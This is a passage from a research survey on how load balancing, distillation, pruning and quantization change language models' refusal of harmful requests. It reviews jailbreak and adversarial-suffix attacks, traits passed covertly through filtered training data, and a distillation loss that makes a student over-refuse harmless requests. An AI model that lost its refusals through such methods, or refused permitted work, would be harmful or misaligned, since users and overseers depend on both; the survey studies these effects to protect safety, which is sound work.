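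*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model that balances its experts mainly with a bias, supplemented by a weak sequence-level loss. The team turned both off during preference training to limit routing drift. They evaluated the finished model on instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat, so their results don't show whether turning balancing off affected refusal.

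OLMoE offers the closest thing to a safety comparison. After pretraining, Muennighoff and colleagues trained it with and without the balancing loss, and the XSTest results hardly changed. The F1 score, which reflects both unsafe responses and over-refusal, was 84.8 with the loss and 84.1 without it after supervised fine-tuning, and 82.1 with it and 82.6 without it after preference training. Replacing the preference method, DPO, with another one, KTO, had a much larger effect, raising the score from 82.6 to 86.6. However, opposite changes in the two kinds of mistake can cancel out in a single F1 score, and XSTest does not include the difficult jailbreak prompts on which routing mattered so much in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

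The same project suggests that pretraining influences the routes more than later stages do. After 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of OLMoE's expert choices already matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, and after 40% of pretraining, up to about 80% matched. The balancing loss was active throughout, so it helped determine the routes long before the model learned to refuse.

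*Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying all of these choices together. Its benchmark, MoE-Bench, covers reasoning, efficiency and safety. To test safety, Qiu, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE under nine schedules that froze the router, the experts or neither in each half of training. They report the least harmful outputs when they trained everything in the first half and froze the router in the second. This would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that routing drift is dangerous.

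The differences are too small and inconsistent to rely on. The safety classifier Llama Guard gave the recommended schedule and unrestricted fine-tuning the same risk score, 0.57, on one set of malicious prompts. On a second set the recommended schedule was slightly worse (0.68 against 0.66), and on a third it was better (0.60 against 0.68). Two columns of the published OLMoE safety scores are identical, which suggests a copying error. A second model, DeepSeek MoE, produced little harmful output under any schedule.

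MoE-Bench compares pretraining with and without the balancing loss, but only for efficiency. It measures specialisation by how much accuracy a model loses when it uses random experts. In six of eight designs, the model trained with the balancing loss was more specialised, usually by less than a percentage point. In one design, the model trained without the loss showed almost no specialisation. These results give no sign that balancing makes experts more alike. But the models were small, and in the reported pretraining results they scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose.

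No published experiment appears to vary the weight of the balancing loss and measure how often the resulting models refuse. We can therefore only infer the effect of balancing on refusal from studies of other questions, and it is uncertain even whether balancing makes models refuse more or less often.

### Dilution or spreading

A load-balancing loss might weaken refusal if a few experts handle most harmful requests. Equalising the load would send some of those requests to other experts and more ordinary text to these few. Training on that text could then overwrite what they had learned about harm. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that balancing losses introduce competing gradients when a developer fine-tunes a model for a particular task.

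Existing models suggest that dilution during pretraining is limited. OLMoE was trained with a balancing loss throughout pretraining, yet harmful requests still follow routes distinctive enough that preserving those routes protects refusal. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) also found that specialisation and balance need not compete. It added two losses meant to make experts more distinct, and the load stayed about as even as with the balancing loss alone. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the paper's measure of imbalance was 2.48 with the balancing loss and 6.14 without it, whether or not the two added losses were present. The paper did not test whether a rare behaviour such as refusal keeps its own route.

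Balancing might instead help by spreading refusal across more experts, so that the model depends less on any one of them. It could also improve rarely used experts by training them on more tokens, so that safety training starts with more experts that work well. He and colleagues point out that an expert the router selects with probability $p$ runs on about $Tp$ of $T$ training tokens. Out of a million tokens, an expert with a probability of 0.001 learns from about 1,000. With perfect balance in OLMoE, which uses eight of 64 experts for each token, each expert would learn from 125,000. He and colleagues also found that rarely used experts contain useful knowledge, since keeping only the most used 75% of experts lowered performance by more than 10%.

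MESA trains particular experts to refuse before relying on them, and it avoids the least used ones. A balancing loss pushes tokens hardest towards the least used experts and does not train them to refuse, so MESA's success does not show that spreading tokens this way would help refusal. In an ablation, Sun and colleagues trained only DeepSeek's router on safety data and left its experts unchanged. The unsafe-response rate fell from 56.6% to 39.8%, compared with 9.1% under MESA. A balancing loss does not provide even the router with safety training, because it responds only to the load on each expert.

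Whether load balancing helps or harms refusal probably depends on when it is active. During pretraining, it prevents collapse and gives more experts enough data, and the model has not yet learned to refuse. During or after safety training, it can move tokens away from experts that have learned to refuse, and SafeMoE's results suggest that this can seriously harm refusal. The OLMoE comparison found no such harm, so the risk may be small when the balancing loss is weak or the routes are already well balanced. Turning balancing off after pretraining is a sensible precaution if the load stays even enough without it, as it did in OLMoE.

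The average unsafe-response rate alone could not distinguish dilution from spreading. Suppose a developer pretrained the same model with several balancing weights and then gave each version identical safety training. Under dilution, versions with higher weights should give more unsafe responses, even when all versions have equal general ability. Spreading could leave the unsafe-response rate unchanged while making refusal more robust, which the developer would see only after removing some experts from each version and measuring refusal again.

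## Distillation: whether the loss or the data weakens refusal

A distillation loss compares the student's output with a teacher's, unlike a load-balancing loss, which depends only on routing. Distillation can therefore teach a student to refuse if the teacher refuses and some training prompts call for a refusal. Even so, distilled models often answer more harmful requests than they did before distillation. The cause could be the loss, the prompts, the teacher's answers or the teacher itself.

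### What the student copies

At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities are called soft targets. The student learns from them which token the teacher rated most likely and how likely it rated the others.

Developers usually measure the mismatch between the two models with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. If $p_v$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $q_v$ is the student's, then

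$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can only refuse a harmful request or comply with it. The teacher's probabilities for the two are 0.95 and 0.05, and the student's are 0.6 and 0.4. Then

$$D_{\text{forward}} = 0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.6} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.4} \approx 0.33$$

$$D_{\text{reverse}} = 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.95} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.05} \approx 0.56$$

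Both divergences fall to zero when the student matches the teacher, so training on either makes this student refuse more often. The push on the student's score for refusing is $p_v - q_v$ with forward KL, which is 0.35 here, and $q_v\,[\ln(p_v/q_v) + D_{\text{reverse}}]$ with reverse KL, which is about 0.61.

The factor $q_v$ in front makes reverse KL's push very small when the student hardly ever refuses. If the student's probability of refusing is 0.001, the push is 0.949 with forward KL and 0.0098 with reverse KL. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that the training time needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/q_v$ for forward KL, but almost like a power of $1/q_v$ for reverse KL. In their experiments, a student learned programming interfaces newer than itself when trained with forward KL, but struggled to learn them with reverse KL.

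*PolicyAlign* (2026) nevertheless prefers reverse KL for safety. A student only needs to stop giving probability to replies that break the policy, which reverse KL penalises heavily. It doesn't need to learn every acceptable refusal. The choice seems reasonable for a student that already refuses fairly often.

Many developers can't see the teacher's probabilities, so they train the student with cross-entropy on answers the teacher wrote. On average this has the same effect as forward KL. In the example, about 95 of every 100 sampled answers would be refusals and five would comply. A developer can delete the five that comply, which is a practical advantage of using written answers.

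A student trained this way learns only from text that it did not write. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position. If the student begins to comply with a harmful request, the teacher can correct it at that point, even if the teacher's own answers would never begin that way.

Distillation losses train the student to copy a teacher, so they directly teach it to refuse only if the data includes harmful prompts. A good teacher nearly always answers harmless prompts, so on those prompts both divergences push the student towards answering.

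### Distillation on harmless instructions

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* compares distillation with plain fine-tuning on the same harmless data. The study paired three teachers with smaller students: Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B with Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-3B. The students, which had already had safety training, trained on about 11,400 instructions from Dolly. For the distilled students, the loss was half cross-entropy on Dolly's answers and half forward KL, while control students used cross-entropy alone.

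The table gives unsafe-response rates on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. All the training here used chat templates, the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. The last column gives the rates for a variant that uses reverse KL.

| Student and test | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.18% | 22.50% | 39.75% | 26.63% |
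| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 28.71% | 30.86% | 30.31% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.56% | 13.25% | 19.56% | 16.88% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 53.18% | 51.36% | 41.29% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.69% | 31.94% | 30.81% | 29.38% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 41.67% | 40.99% | 40.00% |

Every training method, including plain fine-tuning, made every student less safe. On HarmBench, forward KL was clearly worse than plain fine-tuning for Llama, by 17 points. It was also six points worse for Gemma, but the Gemma controls are not very reliable, since two of the study's tables give different SORRY-Bench rates (28.71% and 17.80%) for the same fine-tuned model. In the other four comparisons the gap was about two points or less, and distillation did better in three of them.

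Most of the damage to refusal seems to come from further training on harmless instructions, and the distillation term only sometimes adds to it. The direction of the divergence seems to matter a little. Reverse KL did less harm than forward KL in all six rows, and its students followed ordinary instructions at least as well.

Llama's result on HarmBench still needs an explanation. The gap also appeared after training on plain text without the chat markers, where the rate was 12.19% with fine-tuning, 29.81% with forward KL and 12.56% with reverse KL. These rates suggest that forward KL in particular does harm, but the high figure could also be a quirk of one training run, since an equal mixture of the two divergences gave 12.5% and neither Gemma nor Qwen showed anything similar.

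The teachers may not have been good examples of refusal either. One table describes them as fine-tuned. If they were fine-tuned on the same chat-formatted instructions, they probably refused less often than before, because such training raised Gemma-2-9B's unsafe-response rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.05% to 46.36%.

### Whether the student's chat template is to blame

The study's main claim is that the format of the prompts affects how much distillation weakens refusal. Distillation on plain text usually did much less damage than distillation with chat templates, even though every test used the chat template. To find the cause, the researchers gave the teacher and the student different formats, and they concluded that the student's template is the main cause.

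| Format during distillation | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 12.18% | 26.72% | 11.56% | 16.04% |
| Plain text for both | 29.81% | 27.36% | 14.25% | 19.18% |
| Chat template for teacher only | 11.44% | 26.36% | 12.50% | 16.90% |
| Chat template for student only | 13.44% | 28.33% | 12.75% | 18.33% |
| Chat template for both | 39.75% | 30.86% | 19.56% | 51.36% |

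These numbers don't support that conclusion well. Using the chat template for the student alone raised the rates by 1 to 2 points. Apart from Llama's odd result with plain text, the large rises came only when both models used the chat template, so using it for both matters more than using it for the student alone.

Plain fine-tuning with chat templates raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.18%. The mismatched student in the fourth row trained on the same answers in the same format, with a distillation term added, and its rate was only 18.33%. The study doesn't examine why the rate was lower. Perhaps a teacher that was given differently formatted text held the student close to its original behaviour, or perhaps the conflicting signals kept the student from learning much at all. The results for the mismatched versions cover only safety, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

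Plain text may also have done less damage because the students learned less from it. Their answers scored 24 to 25 for similarity to reference answers, compared with 29 to 30 for students trained with chat templates. The researchers reject this explanation because Llama distilled on plain text scored lower than Llama fine-tuned with the chat template but was less safe. Their argument depends on the same doubtful figure of 29.81%.

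There is better evidence that chat-template distillation changes the students internally. Their refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.75 with the original direction, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for students distilled on plain text. Adding the original direction back to the plain-text students cut unsafe responses on 40 harmful requests from 7.5–15% to 0–5%, though it would probably also make them refuse more harmless requests.

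### When the teacher's answers are the problem

If refusal weakens only because the training data lacks harmful prompts, training on a safe teacher's answers to such prompts should prevent it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* tested this with about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. OpenAI's o1-mini answered them, and three smaller chat models trained on its answers with cross-entropy. The three models were then tested on a separate set of 3,150 prompts to measure how often they gave unsafe responses.

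The researchers also used another model to sort the teacher's answers. It classed 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which were safe but engaged with the subject, for example by discussing a controversial historical event or handling an unsafe role-play. The last column of the table shows the results for students trained on the simple refusals alone.

| Student | Original | All teacher answers | Simple refusals only |
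|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama was too small to distinguish from chance, but the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. The loss was the same in both training runs, so the large improvement in the last column must come from the data. Some of the improvement may come from the amount of data, because the set of simple refusals was also much smaller.

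Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. Simple refusals were only a partial remedy. Gemma remained less safe than before, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by about 4 to 9 points in the three main students. Tests of jailbreaks and mathematics would not detect over-refusal, which seems a real danger after training on only refusals.

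This study used written answers, so it shows that a safe teacher's text can do harm but not what soft targets would have done. It cites an anonymous paper, then under review, which found that matching the teacher's probabilities damaged safety about 50% more than training on its answers. That suggests the loss contributes to the damage. In the template study, however, forward KL was worse than plain fine-tuning for Llama but not for Qwen, although the plain fine-tuning used Dolly's answers rather than the teacher's.

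### Small reasoning models

DeepSeek trained several small Qwen and Llama models on text written by its large reasoning model, R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model distilled this way was less safe than the original in every safety test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found a smaller change across six of these models. Their accuracy at identifying risky content in Chinese was 74.00%, compared with 76.17% for the models they came from, and later safety training raised it to 83.12%. However, a model can still identify risky content after losing the ability to refuse.

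The teacher here, R1, was itself unsafe, so the student's weak refusal is not obviously due to the distillation loss. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 had not had extensive safety training and gave harmful replies to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. A student that copied R1 perfectly would do the same.

Choosing only R1's safe responses doesn't fully solve this. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained on them still produced harmful responses. The reasoning written before the answer often missed that the request was harmful, wavered over whether to fulfil it, or mentioned dangerous details before refusing. The paper identifies the wavering as a key cause. As with o1-mini's boundary answers, the final reply is safe, but the text around it teaches the student to engage with the request.

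The effect also depends on how safe the student already is. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained five reasoning models on safe reasoning written by a larger model that had learned from R1. The unsafe-response rate fell by 9 to 22 percentage points in four of them. The fifth, Qwen3-8B, was the safest before training, and its rate rose from 27.3% to 34.0%. A plausible explanation is that the data made every student behave more like the teacher, which improved only the less safe ones.

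### Letting the student write the answers

Fu and colleagues then replaced the outside teacher with a frozen copy of the student, instructed to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The student doesn't see this instruction. It learns the behaviour from the teacher's probabilities while writing its own answers. They compared this with a method in which the model writes safe answers in advance and then trains on them with cross-entropy. Both methods used prompts from the same set. Each cell gives the average unsafe-response rate, then average over-refusal.

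| Model | Original | Answers written in advance | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% / 1.7% | 19.0% / 14.8% | 15.4% / 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% / 0.2% | 13.8% / 4.6% | 3.9% / 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% / 0.8% | 1.1% / 8.1% | 1.9% / 6.2% |
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | 73.3% / 0.7% | 42.0% / 13.9% | 32.3% / 6.3% |
| R1-distilled, 8B | 54.8% / 0.3% | 10.0% / 8.0% | 8.8% / 4.1% |

On-policy training gave lower unsafe-response rates in four of the five models and lower over-refusal in four. Qwen3-1.7B was the exception on over-refusal, with a large safety gain but more refusals of harmless requests. Scores on mathematics, science and coding were 3 points higher on average with on-policy training.

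The versions compared differ in more than who writes the text and when. The on-policy version used soft targets, and Fu and colleagues had chosen its instruction for harmful prompts from 30 candidates by how often it turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. This makes it hard to know how much of the gain comes from on-policy training itself.

A proposed mechanism is that a KL loss concentrates on the few tokens that decide whether the model refuses. On harmful prompts, the instructed teacher and the original student disagreed most in the first ten tokens of the reply, and the disagreement had largely faded after about 30. A KL loss has little effect where the two models already agree, while cross-entropy gives every token of a long answer the same weight. The KL loss therefore addresses part of the rarity problem, but it doesn't change the share of prompts that are harmful.

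The results under attack fit this account. When attackers forced the reply to begin by complying, the larger R1-distilled model gave unsafe responses 0.4% of the time with on-policy training and 8.2% of the time without it. On-policy training did worse in three of the five models when the attacker kept rewriting the prompt.

*EOPSA* (2026) argues that the method is wasteful because it supervises every token. The teacher's guidance breaks down once the student has written an unsafe opening, and the safety instruction changes the teacher's style in ways unrelated to safety. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) also warns that the pressure to be safe can affect how expressively the model writes.

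On-policy distillation can also help a model keep refusing after further training. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a teacher whose developers had rewritten unsafe pretraining text into safer versions and added refusals. The student had the same architecture but ordinary pretraining. After on-policy distillation and safety training, its unsafe-response rate was 0.2%, and further training on school mathematics raised it to 5.2%. For a student trained on text the teacher had written, the rate rose from 0.3% to 15.5%. Without distillation, it rose from 2.6% to 14.2%.

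A safety test before the mathematics training would have shown almost no difference between the two kinds of distillation. They also used different divergences, reverse KL for the student's text and forward KL for the teacher's, so either the source of the text or the divergence could explain the safety gap. When a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful, the student distilled on-policy was no safer than one without distillation.

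### A loss that causes over-refusal

Strauss and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the loss itself can change refusal. They distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and let the student write all the answers. Some versions compared the models one token at a time, and another used reverse KL over the whole answer. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests, and the students trained with token-level losses moved towards that rate while also refusing more of the harmful requests. The student trained with the whole-answer loss refused nearly everything.

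The reason is that a loss over whole answers also counts how much the two models will disagree later. Let $R_v$ be the divergence over the rest of the reply once the student has chosen token $v$. Strauss and colleagues prove that the student learns as if the teacher's probability for $v$ were

$$\bar p_v \propto p_v\, e^{-R_v}$$

For example, a teacher might refuse a harmless request with probability 0.1. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the student might differ from the teacher by only 1 nat over the rest of a refusal, but by 10 nats over the rest of a helpful answer. The adjusted probabilities would then be proportional to $0.1\,e^{-1}$ for refusing and $0.9\,e^{-10}$ for helping, and the student would learn as if the teacher refused 99.9% of the time.

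Every version used the same data, teacher and student, so only the loss can explain the difference. A Gemma student showed the same problem. But this loss causes too many refusals, while the usual worry about efficiency training is that it causes too few. Developers also use token-level losses more often.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even if a developer removes every unsafe answer from the training text, the student model may still pick up some of the teacher's traits. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, known as subliminal learning, in *Nature* in April 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct the teacher to love owls, for instance, and then have it write number sequences or continue chess games. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train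 a copy of the original model on what is left. They also train a control model on similar text from a teacher without the instruction, so any extra fondness for owls in the student must have come from the numbers or moves. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) explains the effect as a gradual shift of the student's activations along a direction that represents the trait.

This effect makes the data harder to judge, because text can pass every filter and still transmit a trait. Ordinary cross-entropy on the teacher's text is enough to produce the effect, without a special distillation loss. In these experiments, however, the student starts from the same model as the teacher, unlike when a developer distils a large model into a small one. The finding is more relevant to developers who train several specialists from one model and then merge them.

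### How developers pass on safe behaviour

Developers now commonly use on-policy distillation to merge the skills of specialist models into one student. A developer trains a separate teacher for each skill and matches each training prompt with the teacher best suited to it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, including one for safety and one for abstaining from answering. The developers decided against fine-tuning the student on the teachers' text because it would then get no guidance on the errors it makes in its own text.

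Some distillation recipes have no safety teacher. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a small model for phones and similar devices, lists teachers for code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Such a model has to learn refusal at another stage of training and retain it through distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) warns that distillation towards new teachers can erode what a student already knows. Like Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it uses a frozen earlier version of the student as an extra teacher. In Nemotron, this teacher covers subjects that no specialist teacher does.

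*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that have lost their refusal behaviour through fine-tuning. The original safe model is the teacher for harmful prompts, and the fine-tuned model is the teacher for the task it learned. A safety teacher doesn't have to be usable on its own. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student it trained did not over-refuse.

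*Beam Model Technical Report* is unusual in reporting how safety changed at each stage of training. The model's developer, Reflection, trained one teacher for coding and reasoning and another for safety and conversation, then distilled both into the final model using token-level reverse KL. The safety teacher supervised all the safety prompts. During reinforcement learning, that teacher's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Distillation partly reversed both changes, with refusal of harmful requests falling 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rising 9.9%.

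Reflection saw this pattern repeatedly during development. The final student was somewhat less cautious than its safety teacher, even though the data included harmful prompts and the safety teacher supervised them. The other teacher's influence on the shared parameters, the student's starting point, or the divergence might explain this. The result was probably good for most users, since the model became a little less safe but much more willing to answer harmless requests.

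## Pruning: whether safety is lost before accuracy

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to matter least. These may include parts needed for refusal, depending on how the method measures importance and what text it uses to do so. Developers often use distillation to repair a model after pruning, so a distilled model that refuses too little may have lost its refusals before distillation began.

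### Selection rules and sparsity penalties

One-shot pruning removes weights from a finished model without training it. The oldest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a popular newer method, also considers how active each weight's input is. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, its score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of input $j$'s squared activations over the calibration data, a sample of text that the developer runs through the model. For each output, Wanda ranks the incoming weights by score and sets the lowest-scoring share, often half, to zero. SparseGPT, another one-shot method, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Neither method uses a training loss.

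Other methods learn what to remove. *Sheared LLaMA* (2023) gives each layer, attention head and other component a mask $z_j$, which training pushes towards 0 (remove) or 1 (keep). As *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the number of non-zero masks has no usable gradient, so these methods work with a smooth approximation. To keep $t$ components of one kind, they add a sparsity penalty to the language-modelling loss. In the form that *DRPruning* (2024) gives, the total is

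$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\Big(\sum_j z_j - t\Big) + \phi\Big(\sum_j z_j - t\Big)^2$$

This penalty is an auxiliary loss in the strict sense. Suppose a model has 32 attention heads, the target is 16, and the masks add up to 20. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\phi = 0.01$, the penalty is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.01 \times 16 = 0.56$. Its gradient with respect to each mask is $\lambda + 2\phi \times 4 = 0.18$, regardless of what that head does.

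The penalty therefore controls how many heads the model loses. The language-modelling loss determines which ones, because it rises when a head that helps predict the training text is removed. If the text contains no harmful requests, no term in the total loss rises when a head used only for refusal is removed.

Some developers combine pruning with distillation. Nvidia's Minitron removes about half of Llama-3.1-8B, either as whole layers (the depth version) or as parts of every layer (the width version), then distills on about 94 billion tokens. Minitron uses a selection rule to choose what to remove, and only the distillation involves a training loss. Low-Rank Clone compresses the teacher's weights instead of deleting some of them, and needs about 20 billion tokens.

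### What the calibration text leaves out

Most one-shot methods calibrate on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, according to *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025). These pages contain few requests that a chat model should refuse.

For example, two weights may lead to the same output. The first has a size of 0.5 and an input with a typical activation of 2.0, so it scores 1.0. The second has a size of 0.8, but its input is active mainly on harmful prompts and has an activation of only 0.1 on the calibration text, so it scores 0.08 and Wanda removes it. If that input's activation on a harmful prompt is 3.0, the second weight would have contributed 2.4, more than the 1.0 that the first weight typically contributes.

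Adding harmful prompts to the calibration data would raise the second weight's score. Because Wanda squares the activations before adding them up, rare but strong ones count for more than they would in a plain average. If 1% of the calibration tokens came from harmful prompts, the typical activation would be

$$\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.1^2 + 0.01 \times 3.0^2} \approx 0.32$$

and the score would be about 0.25. That might be enough to save the weight, depending on the cutoff. To match the first weight's score, harmful prompts would have to supply about 17% of the tokens.

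*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) also argues, in general terms, that pruning treats the weights behind safety as redundant because safety is a tiny part of the training objective. But experiments are needed to show whether real models have many weights like the one in the example. Refusal may rely mostly on weights that ordinary text also uses, in which case ordinary calibration data would protect it.

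Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this directly by using Wanda to remove half the weights of two chat models. They calibrated Wanda either on harmful instructions with refusals or on everyday instructions with anything related to safety filtered out. The table gives unsafe-response rates on 100 harmful requests, asked plainly or with an adversarial suffix, a string of text designed to make the model comply.

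| Version | Llama-2-7B, plain | Llama-2-7B, suffix | Llama-3-8B, plain | Llama-3-8B, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 17% | 13% | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, calibrated on harmless text | 17% | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| Magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% | – | – |

On plain requests, the calibration text made no difference for Llama-2 and a difference of three requests for Llama-3. The effect was clearer under attack, where calibrating on refusals prevented most of the damage. The models seem to refuse obviously harmful requests using weights they also use for ordinary text, but resisting attacks may depend on more specialised weights.

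The calibration and test requests came from the same collection, so the benefit could be smaller on other prompts. The scoring also counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as unsafe, so incoherent text might explain part of the 60% for magnitude pruning.

Better calibration data can't always protect refusal. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* chose which layers to remove by measuring how little each one changed its input on 126 examples. A sixth of these came from a set made for safety training, yet the pruned models refused far fewer unsafe prompts. A layer's score averages over all the examples and all the layer's functions, so a layer that matters only for refusal can look dispensable.

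Expert pruning carries a similar risk. In *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts*, Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026) remove the experts a model uses least often when responding to 250 general instructions. An expert used mainly for harmful requests would therefore be a likely candidate for removal. Their safety score would not show this, because it combines tests of gender bias, truthfulness and moral judgement but does not test refusal. The score also changes little with the choice of experts. When they removed half the experts of gpt-oss-20b and briefly retrained it, the model scored 56.1 with their method and 57.8 with random removal, compared with 58.2 for the original.

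### Seven techniques compared

UNICOMP (von Rad et al.) is the broadest comparison, testing seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets. Two of the techniques are one-shot pruning methods (Wanda and SparseGPT), three are quantization methods (AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant), and two combine pruning with distillation (Minitron and Low-Rank Clone). The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Thirty of the datasets measured reliability, which covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.

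Models that kept more of their performance also kept more of their truthfulness, robustness and ethics, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. Retained performance correlated only weakly with fairness and privacy and hardly at all with safety, so von Rad and colleagues conclude that it does not indicate retained safety.

The table shows the percentage of the original model's score that each compressed model kept. The safety score is the published average of the jailbreak, misuse and over-refusal tests. The misuse refusal column shows each model's published refusal rate divided by the original's.

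| Model and technique | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety score | Refusal of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda, half the weights | 84 | 40 | 101 | 90 |
| Llama, Wanda, two in every four | 61 | 31 | 96 | 68 |
| Llama, SparseGPT, half | 86 | 48 | 101 | 92 |
| Llama, SparseGPT, two in every four | 68 | 30 | 99 | 79 |
| Llama, AWQ | 100 | 87 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama, GPTQ | 100 | 81 | 84 | 102 |
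| Llama, SmoothQuant | 97 | 88 | 102 | 100 |
| Llama, Minitron, depth | 92 | 47 | 86 | 41 |
| Llama, Minitron, width | 95 | 61 | 84 | 41 |
| Qwen, Wanda, half | 90 | 79 | 77 | 94 |
| Qwen, Wanda, two in every four | 83 | 51 | 89 | 92 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT, half | 93 | 76 | 78 | 90 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT, two in every four | 85 | 47 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen, AWQ | 99 | 95 | 93 | 98 |
| Qwen, GPTQ | 99 | 99 | 87 | 97 |
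| Qwen, SmoothQuant | 100 | 97 | 96 | 99 |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 92 | 57 | 72 | 89 |

The safety score and the refusal of misuse often disagree, mostly because of the jailbreak test, whose results are hard to trust. Von Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 61.5% of a small sample of jailbreak replies. They don't mention that 13 of the 19 published jailbreak scores match a score in the misuse column to two decimal places, usually one for a different model. The two tests use different prompts, so a copying error seems likely.

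If the 17 compressed models are ranked by refusal of misuse alone, the correlation with their average performance is about 0.83, compared with −0.04 for the published safety score. On these figures, models that kept more of their ability generally also kept more of their refusals.

The figures also suggest that one-shot pruning doesn't destroy refusal before accuracy. In all eight models pruned this way, refusal of misuse survived better than reasoning, and in seven it survived better than knowledge. The true margin could be smaller, because the judge may rate some of a badly damaged model's incoherent replies as harmless. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* also found that refusal survived the removal of layers better than maths did.

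Minitron is the exception, because both versions kept more than 90% of the original model's knowledge but refused only about 36% of misuse requests, down from 87%. The published safety scores of 84 and 86 show little of this drop, partly because both versions also refused fewer harmless requests, which raises the average.

The Minitron models may never have been trained to refuse, which would be a simpler explanation for their results than the distillation that followed pruning. Nvidia released its best-known Minitron models as base models, and von Rad and colleagues do not state whether the ones they tested had learned to refuse. Both versions also lost more than half of their ability to follow instructions, as one would expect of models without post-training. If they were base models, we can learn little about pruning or distillation by comparing them with a chat model. Low-Rank Clone,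 which also involves distillation, kept 89% of Qwen's refusal of misuse.

Calibration text can also strongly affect other abilities. In UNICOMP, Llama pruned with SparseGPT solved 55.0% of school maths problems when von Rad and colleagues calibrated on maths and science questions, compared with 36.9% when they used web text. They did not try calibrating on harmful requests.

### A bias test in which perplexity misleads

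Rath and Maliakkal provide a better example of damage that ordinary quality measures miss. They gave three chat models 12,148 questions about people from different social groups. The context never contained enough information to answer, so the correct choice was always "unknown". Choosing "unknown", like refusing a request, requires the model to withhold an answer it could easily give. They pruned the models with Wanda, using C4 as calibration data.

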